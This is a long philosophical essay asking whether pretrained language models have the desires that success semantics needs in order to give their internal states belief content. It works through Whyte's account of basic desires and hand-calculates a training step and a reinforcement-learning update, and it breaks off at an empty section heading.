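# Do pretrained language models have the desires that success semantics needs for belief?

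## What success semantics says, and what a pretrained language model is

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about the content of mental states. The content of a belief or desire is what it is about, meaning the condition that would make the belief true or satisfy the desire. According to the theory, a belief is true in just those conditions in which acting on it would get the agent what it wants. Someone's belief that the shop is open has that content because the actions it leads to, such as walking there with a bag, will get them what they want if the shop is open. The content of beliefs therefore depends on desires, and a system with no desires would seem to have no beliefs either.

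Language models are an awkward case for this theory. A language model is a computer system that learns from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. In its pretrained form, before a company has turned it into a chat assistant, it has no assigned task or user to please. Yet it carries much information about the world, and that information shapes what it writes. If success semantics is right, whether any of this information amounts to belief depends on whether the model wants anything. Accurate prediction is the obvious candidate for a desire, since training consists in reducing the model's prediction error. But training may select for low error without the model wanting it.

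### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

Success semantics goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and his half of a symposium, Ramsey and Moore (1927), *Facts and Propositions*. Ramsey thought that truth raised no separate problem, because saying it is true that Caesar was murdered is only saying that Caesar was murdered. For him, the hard question was what makes a judgment the judgment that Caesar was murdered rather than some other one.

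Ramsey sketched an answer for one simple sort of belief, using the example of a chicken that leaves a certain kind of caterpillar alone after unpleasant experiences with them. One might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars to be poisonous. Ramsey suggested that its actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". Leaving them alone spares the chicken an illness if they are poisonous, but makes it miss a meal for nothing if they are harmless. The belief is about poison because whether the caterpillars are poisonous determines whether avoiding them is useful. More generally, Ramsey held that where p is the necessary and sufficient condition for some actions to be useful, one might call those actions a belief that p.

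The word "useful" implicitly refers to desires. Abstaining from a poisonous caterpillar is useful to a chicken that wants to eat and does not want to be ill, but it would be a mistake for a chicken that wanted to be ill.

Ramsey offered this as an account of only some beliefs. After giving the example, he turned to beliefs that people express in words, which he thought were the more proper subject for logic. That restriction matters for language models because they output only words. But Ramsey still thought the importance of these beliefs lay in their causes and, above all, their effects. He suggested that the only reason to want to believe a thing when it is true is that the effects of doing so are "more often satisfactory".

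J. T. Whyte dropped the restriction in 1990 and applied the idea to every belief. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) quotes the principle from which most later discussion starts: a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire the belief might combine with, the action the two would cause fulfils that desire.

The phrase "any desire" makes the principle more than a remark about useful beliefs. Suppose several people believe that there are cookies in the cupboard. A hungry one opens it, a host reaches in to serve the guests, and a parent who wants to keep the cookies from the children locks the door. Their desires and actions differ, but each of them succeeds only if the cookies are there. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) stress that the truth condition is what stays the same in the world whatever goal the agent pursues. They add that the principle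 covers the actions a belief would lead to as well as those it does lead to. A false belief that happens to lead to success once is therefore no counterexample, because the same belief would lead to failure when combined with other desires.

### Two rules that use each other

According to Whyte's principle, in the form that matters here, a state is a belief that P if it tends to combine with the agent's desires to cause behaviour that would satisfy those desires if P were true. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of a brain state that is a person's belief that there is a desk in the room. Together with the desire to have exactly one desk there, this state leads the person to turn down a friend's offer of another. Turning down the offer satisfies the desire if the room does contain a desk.

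This explains the belief in terms of the desire, so a complete theory must also explain what makes the other state a desire for exactly one desk. The natural answer is a matching rule, the desire rule, which says that a state is a desire for O if it tends to combine with the agent's beliefs to cause behaviour that would bring about O if those beliefs were true. Robert Stalnaker presented both rules together in 1984. In a passage quoted in Stanley's *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, Stalnaker calls belief and desire "correlative dispositional states of a potentially rational agent" and defines each by what it disposes the agent to do, given the other.

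The problem with such a correlation is that different pairs of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. Suppose a man takes an umbrella when he goes out. The ordinary explanation is that he thinks it will rain, wants to stay dry, and would rather not carry an umbrella unnecessarily. But he might take it because he thinks it will stay dry, if he enjoys getting soaked when it rains and likes using a furled umbrella as a walking stick in fine weather.

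It does not help to watch him on other days. The two explanations fit his whole pattern of behaviour equally well:

| | What he believes when he takes the umbrella | What he believes when he leaves it at home | What he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary man | It will rain | It will stay dry | An umbrella in the rain, free hands in dry weather |
| Eccentric | It will stay dry | It will rain | A soaking in the rain, a walking stick in dry weather |

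Both rows obey both rules. Given the ordinary desires, taking the umbrella succeeds if it rains, so the belief rule makes the state behind the action a belief in rain. Given the eccentric desires, the same action succeeds if it stays dry, so the rule makes the same state a belief in dry weather. Likewise, the desire rule assigns whichever desires fit the belief we start with. Even if we exchange rain and dry weather in everything the man believes, and adjust everything he wants to match, each of his actions makes as much sense as before.

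We don't take the eccentric reading seriously about a real neighbour, partly because we know a lot about what people want and partly because he reached for his umbrella after looking at dark clouds. On Stalnaker's theory, as Stanley explains, what an agent believes depends on what causes the belief as well as on the actions it leads to. Under optimal conditions, an agent believes that p only if p, and because of p or something that entails p. A theory based only on the success of actions can't appeal to these causes, so it has to rely on the agent's desires to settle what the agent believes.

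Definitions that refer to each other can be legitimate, and philosophers have a standard method for handling them, which Ramsey invented and Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed. One replaces the terms "belief" and "desire" with variables and claims that there are states related in the way the definitions describe. This works only if the description is rich enough to pick out the right states. From the belief rule and the desire rule alone, one can claim only that two kinds of state jointly produce behaviour that fulfils the one if the other is true, which leaves "fulfils" and "true" unexplained. Whyte tried to solve this problem by looking for basic desires, whose content can be fixed without mentioning any belief. Others have looked to biological function for the same purpose. Dokic and Engel think that no independent account of what satisfies a desire is available, but they still defend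 the principle about belief.

### Why a true belief may not be enough

Most of the early criticism of Whyte was instead about the word "guarantees". One true belief does not guarantee success, since the agent may also act on false ones. Simon Blackburn pressed this objection, and defenders have a reasonable answer. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard contributes to many possible actions, combined with different beliefs each time. Each action is like one equation with several unknowns, and with enough equations one can solve for the content of each belief.

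Robert Brandom went further in 1994, objecting that an agent whose beliefs are all true may still fail because, in the words that Dokic and Engel quote, "ignorance is no less a threat than error". In Nanay's example, someone goes to fetch cookies and is right about the cupboard, room and floor where they are kept, but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. The person fails to get the cookies without having any false belief that explains the failure.

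Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way, and that in this case the further belief is false. Nanay argues that this reply fails on either reading. If the further belief is supposed to help cause people to act, then they often lack it. Someone can lack the belief that there is an obstacle without believing that there is none, and people regularly attempt things they think they have only some chance of achieving. If the further belief is instead defined as whatever belief would, if true, complete the guarantee of success, then the guarantee holds by definition and the principle no longer explains anything.

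Dokic and Engel defend the guarantee differently, by arguing that most of the beliefs it requires are implicit. A person who lifts a glass has not considered whether someone has glued it to the table. But by lifting it, they are in a position to know that it is not glued down, much as someone who sees that it is raining is in a position to know that their eyes are working. On their view, the agent need not have thought of every possible obstacle, but must be able to form a justified belief about each one if the question came up. This seems to me to fit successful action better than failed action.

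Someone who tugs at a glued-down glass has no successful lift to learn from, and failed cases like this are the ones where the principle requires a false belief.

Nanay's own proposal sets a lower standard, on which a correct representation makes success more likely but does not guarantee it. To eat an apple, a person has to represent its location, size and rough weight. Getting these right raises the chance of grasping the apple, whatever else the person gets wrong, though it could still explode on contact.

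Nanay makes this claim only for the states that directly guide movement, and denies that these are beliefs. The argument uses a demonstration in which people practise throwing a basketball while wearing goggles that shift the visual scene to one side. When they take the goggles off, they miss the basket at first and recover after several throws. Throughout the recovery, they see the basket in front of them and believe it is there. The state that guides the throws changes while these beliefs stay the same, so that state is not one of the beliefs.

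Shojaeenejad nonetheless applies the weaker standard to beliefs, starting from whole sets of beliefs and asking what raises the probability of success. The debate has continued since then, and González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, considers the theory's problems unsolved.

The word "tends" in the belief rule reflects the weaker standard, which seems more defensible. But the choice makes little difference to desire's role in the theory, because something has to determine what counts as success whether truth guarantees it or only makes it likelier.

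### What a base model is

A language model is a large neural network, made of simple units connected in layers. Each connection has a number, called its weight. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the network processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. After "To be or not to", a trained model might give the highest probability to "be".

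Training starts with weights that produce useless predictions and improves them against real text. At each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and computes a number, the loss:

loss = −log P(the token that came next, given the tokens before it)

If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss (using natural logarithms) is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. The program then adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over a body of text that often contains trillions of words.

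After training, a program generates text by feeding the model some opening words, picking a token according to the probabilities the model outputs, adding it to the text and feeding the longer text back in. The text and the activity inside the network change at every step, but the weights stay fixed.

This training produces a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. Millière and Buckner call it a "completion engine". It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. If someone types in a question, a base model may answer it, or may add four more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. The assistants most people know are base models that have had further training, called post-training. Developers train the model on selected examples of requests and good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour answers that are helpful,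 honest and harmless. An assistant may have acquired something like aims from post-training, which a base model has not had.

The probabilities a base model outputs are probabilities of words, so they don't show what, if anything, it believes. A good model will give a high probability to "flat" after "Members of the Flat Earth Society hold that the Earth is", whether or not it represents the Earth as flat. Millière and Buckner report the same difficulty as a gap between the probability of a token and a degree of belief in a proposition. Success semantics also doesn't start from degrees of belief. Dokic and Engel hold that its principle first fixes the content of full beliefs, and that degrees of belief presuppose a content to be confident in. If a base model has beliefs, they are more likely to be among the internal states that shape its predictions than in the probabilities it outputs.

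### The puzzle

There is good evidence that such internal states exist. The words "The keys to the cabinet" call for "are", not "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Language models usually get this right. Researchers can read from a model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural, and Millière and Buckner report that erasing this information makes the model worse at matching verbs to subjects. So the model has a state that carries information about the subject and helps produce the verb.

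Under the belief rule, whether that state is a belief that the subject is plural depends on what the model wants, as in the umbrella example. If the model wants to write verbs that agree with their subjects, writing "are" succeeds if the subject is plural, so the state is a belief that the subject is plural. If it wanted verbs that clash with their subjects, writing "are" would succeed if the subject were singular, so the same state would be a belief that the subject is singular. If the model wants nothing, no outcome counts as success, and the rule assigns the state no content.

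In the umbrella example, we could rely on what we know about people. We have no comparable knowledge of base models, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have desires. Millière and Buckner report that Dung (2024) counts accurate text prediction among the objectives these systems pursue. Butlin (2025) has a stricter standard for desire, which requires a system to use its goals in practical reasoning and to have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models don't meet this standard because designers specify their goals. Training alone doesn't settle the question either. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that training reduces prediction error. It would be just as hasty to infer that the model wants low error.

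The puzzle, then, runs as follows:

1. On success semantics, a state has the content of a belief only through the desires with which it would combine to produce action.
2. A base model has no obvious desires.
3. So either something supplies the desires after all, or a base model has no beliefs on this theory, or the theory must change.

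## A person who wants cherries: how the theory fixes what a desire is for

It is hard to judge whether a base model has desires without knowing what makes a state a desire for one thing rather than another. It makes sense to start with someone who clearly has desires, such as Prema, who wants some cherries. Success semantics has to explain what makes some state of her brain a desire for cherries, and not for plums or a walk to the market.

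The desire rule can't settle this on its own. As with the man and his umbrella, what Prema's walk to a market stall shows about her desires depends on her beliefs, and what it shows about her beliefs depends on her desires.

Some defenders of the theory accept this circle. Dokic and Engel think it harmless as long as there is independent evidence for attributing either the beliefs or the desires. Shojaeenejad replies that this turns the theory into a guide for working out what people believe, when it was meant to explain what makes a state the belief it is. *Tempered Pragmatism* (Rumfitt 2016) examines the version held by D. H. Mellor, who took the contents of desires as understood and thought that belief, desire and action could define one another as harmlessly as force and mass do in Newton's mechanics. That position is easy to accept when the agent is a person, because we know a good deal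 about what people want, but it doesn't help with a system that may not want anything.

In a 1991 passage quoted in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006), Whyte suggested that a few desires, the basic desires, might get their content in some other way. The belief rule could then give the content of the beliefs that combine with them, the desire rule could give the content of further desires that combine with those beliefs, and so on. The content of all the other beliefs and desires would therefore depend on the basic desires.

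### What ends a desire and what rewards it

Whyte began with Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. Prema stops looking for cherries once she has some. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that the wrong things can also make a desire go away. A hard blow to the stomach will end an appetite, but a hungry person does not want to be hit. Chandler adds that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end a strong ambition.

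Whyte therefore added a condition that draws on the psychology of learning. On the resulting account, a state D is a basic desire for an outcome O if O would do two things:

- end D's influence on the agent's behaviour;
- do so in a way that makes the agent more likely, the next time D is active, to do whatever led to O.

An outcome gives a desire reinforcing satisfaction when it ends the desire and also makes the person more likely to repeat the action that led to it. Shojaeenejad gives the example of someone who is hungry late at night. Finding an open restaurant ends the hunger and makes the person more likely to go there the next time they are hungry late at night. Watching a disgusting video may also end the hunger, but it doesn't make them more likely to watch one the next time they want food. So the hunger is a desire for food and not for disgusting videos.

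Both conditions describe causes and effects and make no mention of belief. An observer could in principle check them without knowing what the agent thinks, as the theory requires at this point.

Someone might object that people often go on wanting a thing after they get it, as when a person finishes a cup of tea and wants more. Whyte answers that the desire for the first cup has gone and a desire for another has replaced it.

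On Whyte's account, the content of a desire depends on what would reinforce the agent's behaviour, so the agent needs no history of reinforcement. A similar theory, proposed by the philosopher Fred Dretske in 1988, does require that history, because it makes content depend on what has in fact reinforced the agent's behaviour. Philosophers test theories of this kind on Swampman, an imaginary being who comes into existence by chance with a body and brain exactly like an adult human's but has never learned anything. Shojaeenejad points out that, on Whyte's account, Swampman could have desires from the first moment, even if he died a few seconds later, because satisfying them would have reinforced whatever he had done.

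### Hidden cherries and imitation cherries

Whyte saw that the account goes wrong even for something as simple as wanting cherries, and that it does so in both directions.

Suppose someone slips cherries into Prema's handbag while she is looking elsewhere. She wanted cherries and now has them, so her desire is fulfilled. But she doesn't know this, so she goes on looking, and getting the cherries doesn't make her more likely to repeat anything she did earlier. Her desire has been fulfilled without any reinforcing satisfaction.

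Suppose Prema wants to eat only genuine cherries, because she believes they are healthier, but can't tell them from imitations that taste the same. A seller gives her imitations. She eats them, stops wanting cherries, and is more likely to go back to that seller. Her desire has been satisfied, and the satisfaction has reinforced her behaviour, but the desire has not been fulfilled. Whyte's two conditions imply that she wanted cherries or imitation cherries, when she wanted to avoid the imitations.

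Whyte repaired the theory by saying that a basic desire is for whatever would give it reinforcing satisfaction under normal conditions, and that conditions are not normal in either story. This requires a definition of "normal". Whyte could not define normal conditions as those in which reinforcing satisfaction accompanies fulfilment, because fulfilment is what the account has to explain. He also could not define them as the conditions that usually hold, because mistakes can be usual, for example if every stall in Prema's town sells imitations.

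Whyte's revised account appeals to perception instead. On this account, a basic desire is for O only if O would still give it reinforcing satisfaction however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, Prema would notice the cherries in her bag and taste the difference between imitation cherries and real ones.

In 2007 the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi objected that this is still circular, because to decide what counts as an improvement, in words that Shojaeenejad quotes, "assumptions have to be made about what I want". Her objection seems right, though it takes more argument than the quoted remark provides. One could reply that improving someone's perception just means enabling them to tell more things apart, which doesn't presuppose any desires. But if every such gain counts, then what Prema wants depends on how she would react if she could perceive subatomic particles,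 and that seems irrelevant to her liking for cherries. The account needs her to gain one ability in particular, telling cherries from imitations, and the only reason to single it out is that cherries are what she wants.

Better perception might also change what Prema wants. She now enjoys cherries of widely varying acidity. With a finer palate, she might want only those with one exact level of acidity, and most cherries would no longer satisfy her. Whyte's test would then imply that ordinary cherries were never what she wanted. It is more sensible to say she used to want any cherries and has become fussier, but we can say this only if we already know what she wanted before.

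Shojaeenejad describes another case that the repair does not solve. Prema is paralysed, and some outside force puts real cherries in her mouth and makes her chew and swallow them. Her desire to eat cherries is fulfilled, but however good her perception is, she has done nothing that could become more likely in future.

### Starting from sensations

In both the handbag story and the imitation story, Prema stops searching once she thinks she has cherries, whether or not she does. Her desires to own cherries and to eat genuine ones are therefore poor candidates for basic desires, because whether they go away depends on what she believes.

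This suggests keeping Whyte's two conditions, dropping the appeal to normal conditions, and applying the account to a simpler class of desires, sensory inclinations. These are the urges and likings that come with itches, hunger, thirst, pleasure and pain. They are desires for states of the agent, such as the feeling of scratching or the taste of cherries. Shojaeenejad defends this proposal and calls them "immediate desires".

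Imitation cherries are no longer a problem on this view. If Prema has an inclination for a cherry-like taste, an imitation fulfils it by producing that taste. She may also want genuine cherries, but that is a separate desire that needs its own explanation.

Prema also doesn't need any belief about whether she is having the taste. A human infant or a vole can like a taste, and learn to repeat what produced it, without representing that it is tasting anything. An adult can even be wrong about her own inclination. Prema might think that only real cherries will satisfy her craving, and then discover that imitations end it just as well. Shojaeenejad imagines someone who would bet money that a certain action will not produce the taste they crave. If the action does produce it, they will have a stronger tendency to repeat it, whatever they believed beforehand.

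A desire can be fulfilled when there is no action to reinforce, for instance if someone stimulates Prema's brain so that she experiences the taste while doing nothing. Shojaeenejad answers that fulfilment need only tend to reinforce actions. If Prema could bring about the stimulation by pressing a button, the taste would make her more likely to press it again. This seems a fair answer, since a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

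Shojaeenejad thinks a being need not be conscious to have basic desires. On this view, the mechanism of reinforcement must respond directly to the inner state, rather than to some outside sign that usually goes with it, but the inner state need not be an experience.

Shojaeenejad adapts Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat. The same device could control the brightness of a lamp or the level of a water tank, so nothing in an ordinary thermostat is specifically about temperature, even if we might say it believes the room is cold. But as engineers give it more things to do, such as ordering fuel, and add several internal states that act as goals and several that guide its pursuit of them, it becomes harder to interpret those states as being about anything but the room and the fuel. If the device also keeps trying until it reaches one of its goal states, and afterwards repeats what worked,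 Shojaeenejad sees no reason to deny that it has a genuine desire. So this version of the theory doesn't exclude machines in principle.

Hunger, however, may be a bad example of a desire for an inner state. In *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, Matthen argues that it is simply a desire to eat. An animal might always be hungry and eat as constantly as it breathes. Eating would never make it less hungry, yet it would eat because it was hungry. The same could be true of a person with an eating disorder who knows that no amount of food will end the hunger. On Whyte's account, the hunger in these cases could not be a desire to eat, because eating does not make it go away.

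Matthen accepts the link with learning, and treats a desire as a state whose fulfilment rewards the action that led to it. But on this view, the food rewards a hungry rat, and the later restoration of its blood sugar does not. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) denies that hunger is a desire of any kind and classes it as a basic drive, arguing that experiments on incentive learning show that drives and desires influence action in different ways.

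Matthen's examples count more against the idea that satisfaction ends a desire than against the idea that it reinforces behaviour. A defender of Whyte could say that eating would end the hunger of any creature whose appetite worked properly, but would then have to explain "properly", which again requires defining normal conditions. The craving for a cherry-like taste is a safer example than hunger. Matthen would still resist the claim that what the agent craves is something inside the agent, because he takes pleasure and disgust to be evaluations of the things we consider eating.

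### Building beliefs on inclinations

Suppose Prema has an inclination for a cherry-like taste. There is a mug of juice on her desk, and some state of her brain combines with the inclination to make her drink from it. Drinking will satisfy the inclination if the juice tastes of cherries. By the belief rule, this brain state is a belief that the juice tastes of cherries. Shojaeenejad calls this a level-1 belief, because it gets its content from immediate desires alone.

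Once there are several level-1 beliefs, the desire rule can give content to desires for things other than sensations. Suppose Prema believes there is no cherry-tasting juice in her fridge and that a certain brand tastes of cherries. Another state combines with these beliefs to make her buy one bottle of that brand and put it in the fridge. If her beliefs are true, the result is one bottle of cherry-tasting juice in the fridge, so this is what she wants.

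She can be wrong about whether she has got what she wants, for example if the bottle contains something else. The theory can allow for this mistake without mentioning normal conditions, because it does not define this desire by what reinforces it. Desires of this kind help give content to more complex beliefs, which help give content to more complex desires, and so on.

Prema's desire for genuine cherries belongs to a level much higher than level 1. Level-1 beliefs distinguish only between things that look, taste or feel different to her. To care whether a fruit that tastes exactly like a cherry really is one, she must be able to represent the causes of her experiences and ask whether two similar experiences have the same kind of cause. The theory's account of how the levels get this far is unfinished.

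An agent's surroundings also help determine what her lowest-level beliefs are about. Imagine that scientists move Prema's brain to a vat and connect it to a computer program that preserves every link between the movements she tries to make and the sensations that follow. Whether her actions satisfy her inclinations would then depend on the program, so facts about the program, rather than about juice or mugs, would make her level-1 beliefs true or false.

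Chandler argued that Whyte's construction could not get past its first step. Suppose we know what one basic desire is for, and want to know the content of a belief that combines with it. Whyte's principle covers every desire the belief might combine with, so if there are others, we can't apply it until we know what they are for, which we don't yet. If the belief combines with no other desires, we can work out its content, but it can't help us find what any other desire is for.

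Shojaeenejad's levels avoid this dilemma by weakening the principle. The content of a level-1 belief depends only on how it combines with immediate desires, even though the belief may later combine with other desires. This weaker principle loses some of the original's appeal, which was that a true belief serves an agent well whatever they want. The theory now depends on the assumption that a content worked out from a few cravings will also explain why the belief is useful for other purposes. This is plausible for a belief about what is in a mug, but less so for beliefs that have little to do with any craving.

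Chandler also raised a doubt about the desire rule. If an agent's beliefs are true, an action may be certain to bring about many things the agent doesn't care about. Suppose Prema walks to the market by the only route she knows, which goes through a park. If her beliefs are true, the walk will get her cherries and take her through the park, and the rule doesn't determine which of these she wanted.

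One way to find out what she wants is to consider what she would do if she had different beliefs. If she thought there was a quicker route along the street, she would take it and miss the park. If she thought the market had run out of cherries, she would not go through the park. This test rules out most side effects, leaving only those that would follow from every way of getting cherries she might try.

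### How much a fixed desire settles

Even if we knew exactly what Prema wanted, that might not settle what she believes. González de Prado Salas argues that the success of an action depends on too many things besides the truth of the belief behind it. This criticism concerns the content of beliefs rather than of desires, so a better account of basic desires would not answer it.

Suppose someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. They might act on this belief by using the water to cook fresh pasta or to set the 100°C mark on a thermometer. Rotten pasta would make the cooking fail but wouldn't affect the thermometer, while very salty water would make the thermometer wrong but would still cook the pasta. We can conclude that the belief is not about whether the pasta is rotten or how salty the water is.

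But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, because it makes water boil at a much lower temperature. Judging by these two actions alone, the belief could be that the water is boiling and the air pressure is not very low. Another action might rule this out, but there may always be some further obstacle that all the person's possible actions share. People are disposed to act on a belief in only a limited number of ways, and González de Prado Salas thinks the problem is especially pressing for young children and animals, whose beliefs guide only a few kinds of action. Level-1 beliefs seem to have the same problem, since only a few cravings determine their content.

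Nanay's weaker standard, which Shojaeenejad adopts, requires only that truth make success more likely. González de Prado Salas argues that this leaves too many candidates for the content of a representation. In the example, a frog shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is where the frog represents it as being. But it is also more likely to catch the fly if the fly is slightly to the right of that spot, since a gust of wind might push the tongue that way. And if the frog lives in the northern hemisphere, it is more likely to succeed if the fly is in the northern hemisphere too.

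We can't identify what the frog represents by choosing the condition that most raises its chance of success. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is in the right place and there is also no wind and no falling leaf in the way, but we would not say that it represents all of this. Fixing what an agent wants therefore narrows down what it believes but doesn't always settle it. The more varied the agent's possible actions are, the further its beliefs are narrowed down.

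### Four questions to ask of other systems

Prema's case suggests four questions to ask about any system whose desires are in doubt:

1. Is there a state of the system itself that could be the desire?
2. Can this state be active, and can some outcome satisfy it?
3. Does its satisfaction reinforce whatever led to it?
4. Does it combine with different beliefs to produce different behaviour?

Prema's craving for a cherry-like taste meets every condition. It is a state she is in, it comes and goes, the taste satisfies it and makes her more likely to repeat what she did, and it leads her to the mug or the fridge depending on where she thinks the juice is.

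Every version of the theory requires a desire to be a state of the system itself, because the theory's rules are about states that cause an agent's behaviour. A farmer may want heavier hens and breed them for weight, but this desire is a state of the farmer, not of the hens. Every version also requires that some outcomes satisfy the agent and others don't, because otherwise nothing would count as success.

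Desires must combine with different beliefs if the theory is meant to explain belief, as it is for Whyte, Mellor (as Rumfitt presents him), and Shojaeenejad. Nanay's narrower version does not need this because it is not a theory of belief.

Whyte's account and Shojaeenejad's revision of it both require reinforcement, as well as the stronger condition that satisfaction end a desire's influence. Mellor's and Nanay's versions require neither. Other theories of desire use different criteria. One in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, defines a desire as a state with the function of producing actions. A system without reinforcement might therefore still have desires, but something else would have to determine what they were for.

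Whyte's account concerns what satisfaction would do, so a system can meet its standard without ever having learned from a satisfied desire. But a system fails the standard if nothing that happens to it could change what it does the next time the desire is active.

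## A model in training: whose goal is low loss?

Training constantly changes a base model's weights, and each change tends to reduce the loss on similar text. If a language model ever wants low loss, training is the most promising place to look for that desire. A small example shows what a training step does to a model.

### One training step by hand

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of only three words. Its training text begins "She put the kettle on the", and the next word is "stove". The network gives each word a score, which can be any number, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

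P(word) = e^(that word's score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all three words)

Suppose the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.2, "table" 0.5 and "shelf" 0.3. The correct word is "stove", so the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61.

The training program then works out how the loss would change if each score went up slightly. This rate of change is the gradient. With the softmax, the gradient for a wrong word is simply its probability, and for the correct word it is the probability minus 1. Here the gradients are −0.8 for "stove", 0.5 for "table" and 0.3 for "shelf". Raising the score of "stove" would lower the loss, and raising either of the others would increase it. The program therefore moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. If it multiplies the gradients by a step size of 0.5, the result is:

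| Word | Probability before | Gradient | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove (correct) | 0.200 | −0.8 | +0.40 | 0.315 |
| table | 0.500 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0.412 |
| shelf | 0.300 | +0.3 | −0.15 | 0.273 |

The loss is now −log 0.315, or about 1.15.

In a real model, the weights produce the scores, so the program can't set the scores directly. It works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight affected the scores, then adjusts the weights to push the scores in the right direction. It averages the corrections over many predictions before changing the weights, but the correction for each prediction has the form shown here.

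The correction gets smaller as the prediction improves. If the model had given "stove" a probability of 0.99, the gradient on its score would have been −0.01, and the step would have barely changed the model. The model also never has to choose a word, because the program compares all three probabilities with the right answer and the text continues with "stove" whatever the model predicted.

### How learning from reward differs

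In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes depending on that reward. Suppose the same three-word model now picks the word "table". In one simple form of reinforcement learning, the program strengthens the pick in proportion to its reward. With a reward of 1 and the same step size, the probability of "table" rises from 0.5 to about 0.59. With a reward of 0, nothing changes. Either way, the reward for "stove" remains unknown unless the model picks it.

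Actions in reinforcement learning usually affect what happens next as well. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games as well as people do, from only the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates the value of each action it could take, meaning the total reward it can expect to follow. After each action, it corrects its estimate in proportion to this error:

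reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − (value of the action just taken)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that opening a door in a game earns nothing, but taking the gem behind it earns 10 points. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time through, opening the door has an error of zero. Taking the gem has an error of 10, so its estimated value rises to 5. The second time, the error for opening the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25. The system now favours opening the door, although this has never earned a point, because it leads to the gem.

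### The case for calling low loss a desire

Training seems to fit the reinforcement half of Whyte's account of basic desires well. When the program corrects the prediction about the kettle, it strengthens the connections that made "stove" more likely and weakens those that made it less likely. After billions of corrections, the model consists largely of whatever lowered the loss. If Prema's craving is for the taste that strengthens her habits, it seems a model's desire should be for the low loss that strengthens its connections.

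Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make a similar argument about aims, as part of a wider case that ChatGPT has a complete set of mental states. A juicer gets its aim from its designer, and a heart gets its aim from natural selection. Neither explanation fits a trained network well, because nobody designs the individual weights and the network has no ancestors. But the network has a developmental history, in which weights that score well carry over into the next round more than weights that score badly. Cappelen and Dever think it would be "unacceptably anthropocentric" to accept that feedback from evolution creates aims but deny that feedback from training does.

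However, they think the aim ChatGPT acquires in this way is truth. Most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to say true things, and training made the model produce text like theirs. Emma Borg, whom they quote, thinks the standard for such a model's output is plausibility. Truth, plausibility and low loss all fit the same training history, much as cherries and imitation cherries both fitted Prema's behaviour at the market stall. So even if training creates an aim, we need a further argument to show that the aim is low loss.

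### Testing low loss against the checklist

It is hard to find a state of the model that could be a desire for low loss. The training program computes the loss using a token that the model has not yet received. That alone doesn't rule out such a desire, because a game's score also reaches DQN from outside. But DQN contains estimates of future reward and uses them to choose its actions, whereas a base model can predict text without any estimate of its own loss. It may have one anyway, since the correct token becomes part of its input for the next prediction and some internal state could register how surprising that token was. But the training program doesn't use any such state when it corrects the weights.

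Nothing seems to satisfy the supposed desire for low loss, either. Prema stops looking for cherries once she has the taste she craves. Loss, however, is a matter of degree, and on ordinary text even an ideal predictor could not keep it at zero, because writers could often have chosen a different word. A low loss on one token doesn't stop any process in the model, which makes the next prediction in the same way. A defender could drop the requirement that satisfaction end a desire, as Matthen's examples of constant hunger suggest we should, and rely on reinforcement alone.

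But training resembles reinforcement less than it first appears to, because reinforcement strengthens what the agent did. In the example, the model mostly predicted "table", and the training step made it more likely to predict "stove". It is as if someone who walked to a closed restaurant came home more inclined to visit an open one they had never tried. The correction is also smallest when the model predicts well. The step did strengthen some connections that were already pushing towards "stove", but this happened because the program had the right answer, and the model did nothing whose outcome could have been good or bad.

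Once the weights are fixed, nothing reinforces the model. Whyte's account concerns only what would reinforce behaviour, so a defender could say that low loss would still reinforce the model's behaviour if someone resumed training. But that depends on the training program. If the program reversed the sign of the loss, training would push the same model towards bad predictions, so by this test the model wants high loss just as much as low loss. The problem doesn't arise for Prema because the mechanism that reinforces her behaviour is part of her own brain.

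For a model's internal states to be beliefs while it generates text, the desires they combine with must be present at that time. A desire for low loss that belongs to the model and the training program as a single system would not meet this requirement once training ends. That system contains the loss and responds to it, but people go on to use the model without the training program.

The remaining question is whether a desire for low loss combines with different beliefs to produce different behaviour. We can't tell from training, because the model only outputs probabilities there for a text that someone else has already written. It might behave differently when it writes the text itself, for example by steering toward predictable passages.

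### Disposition, pleasure and reward

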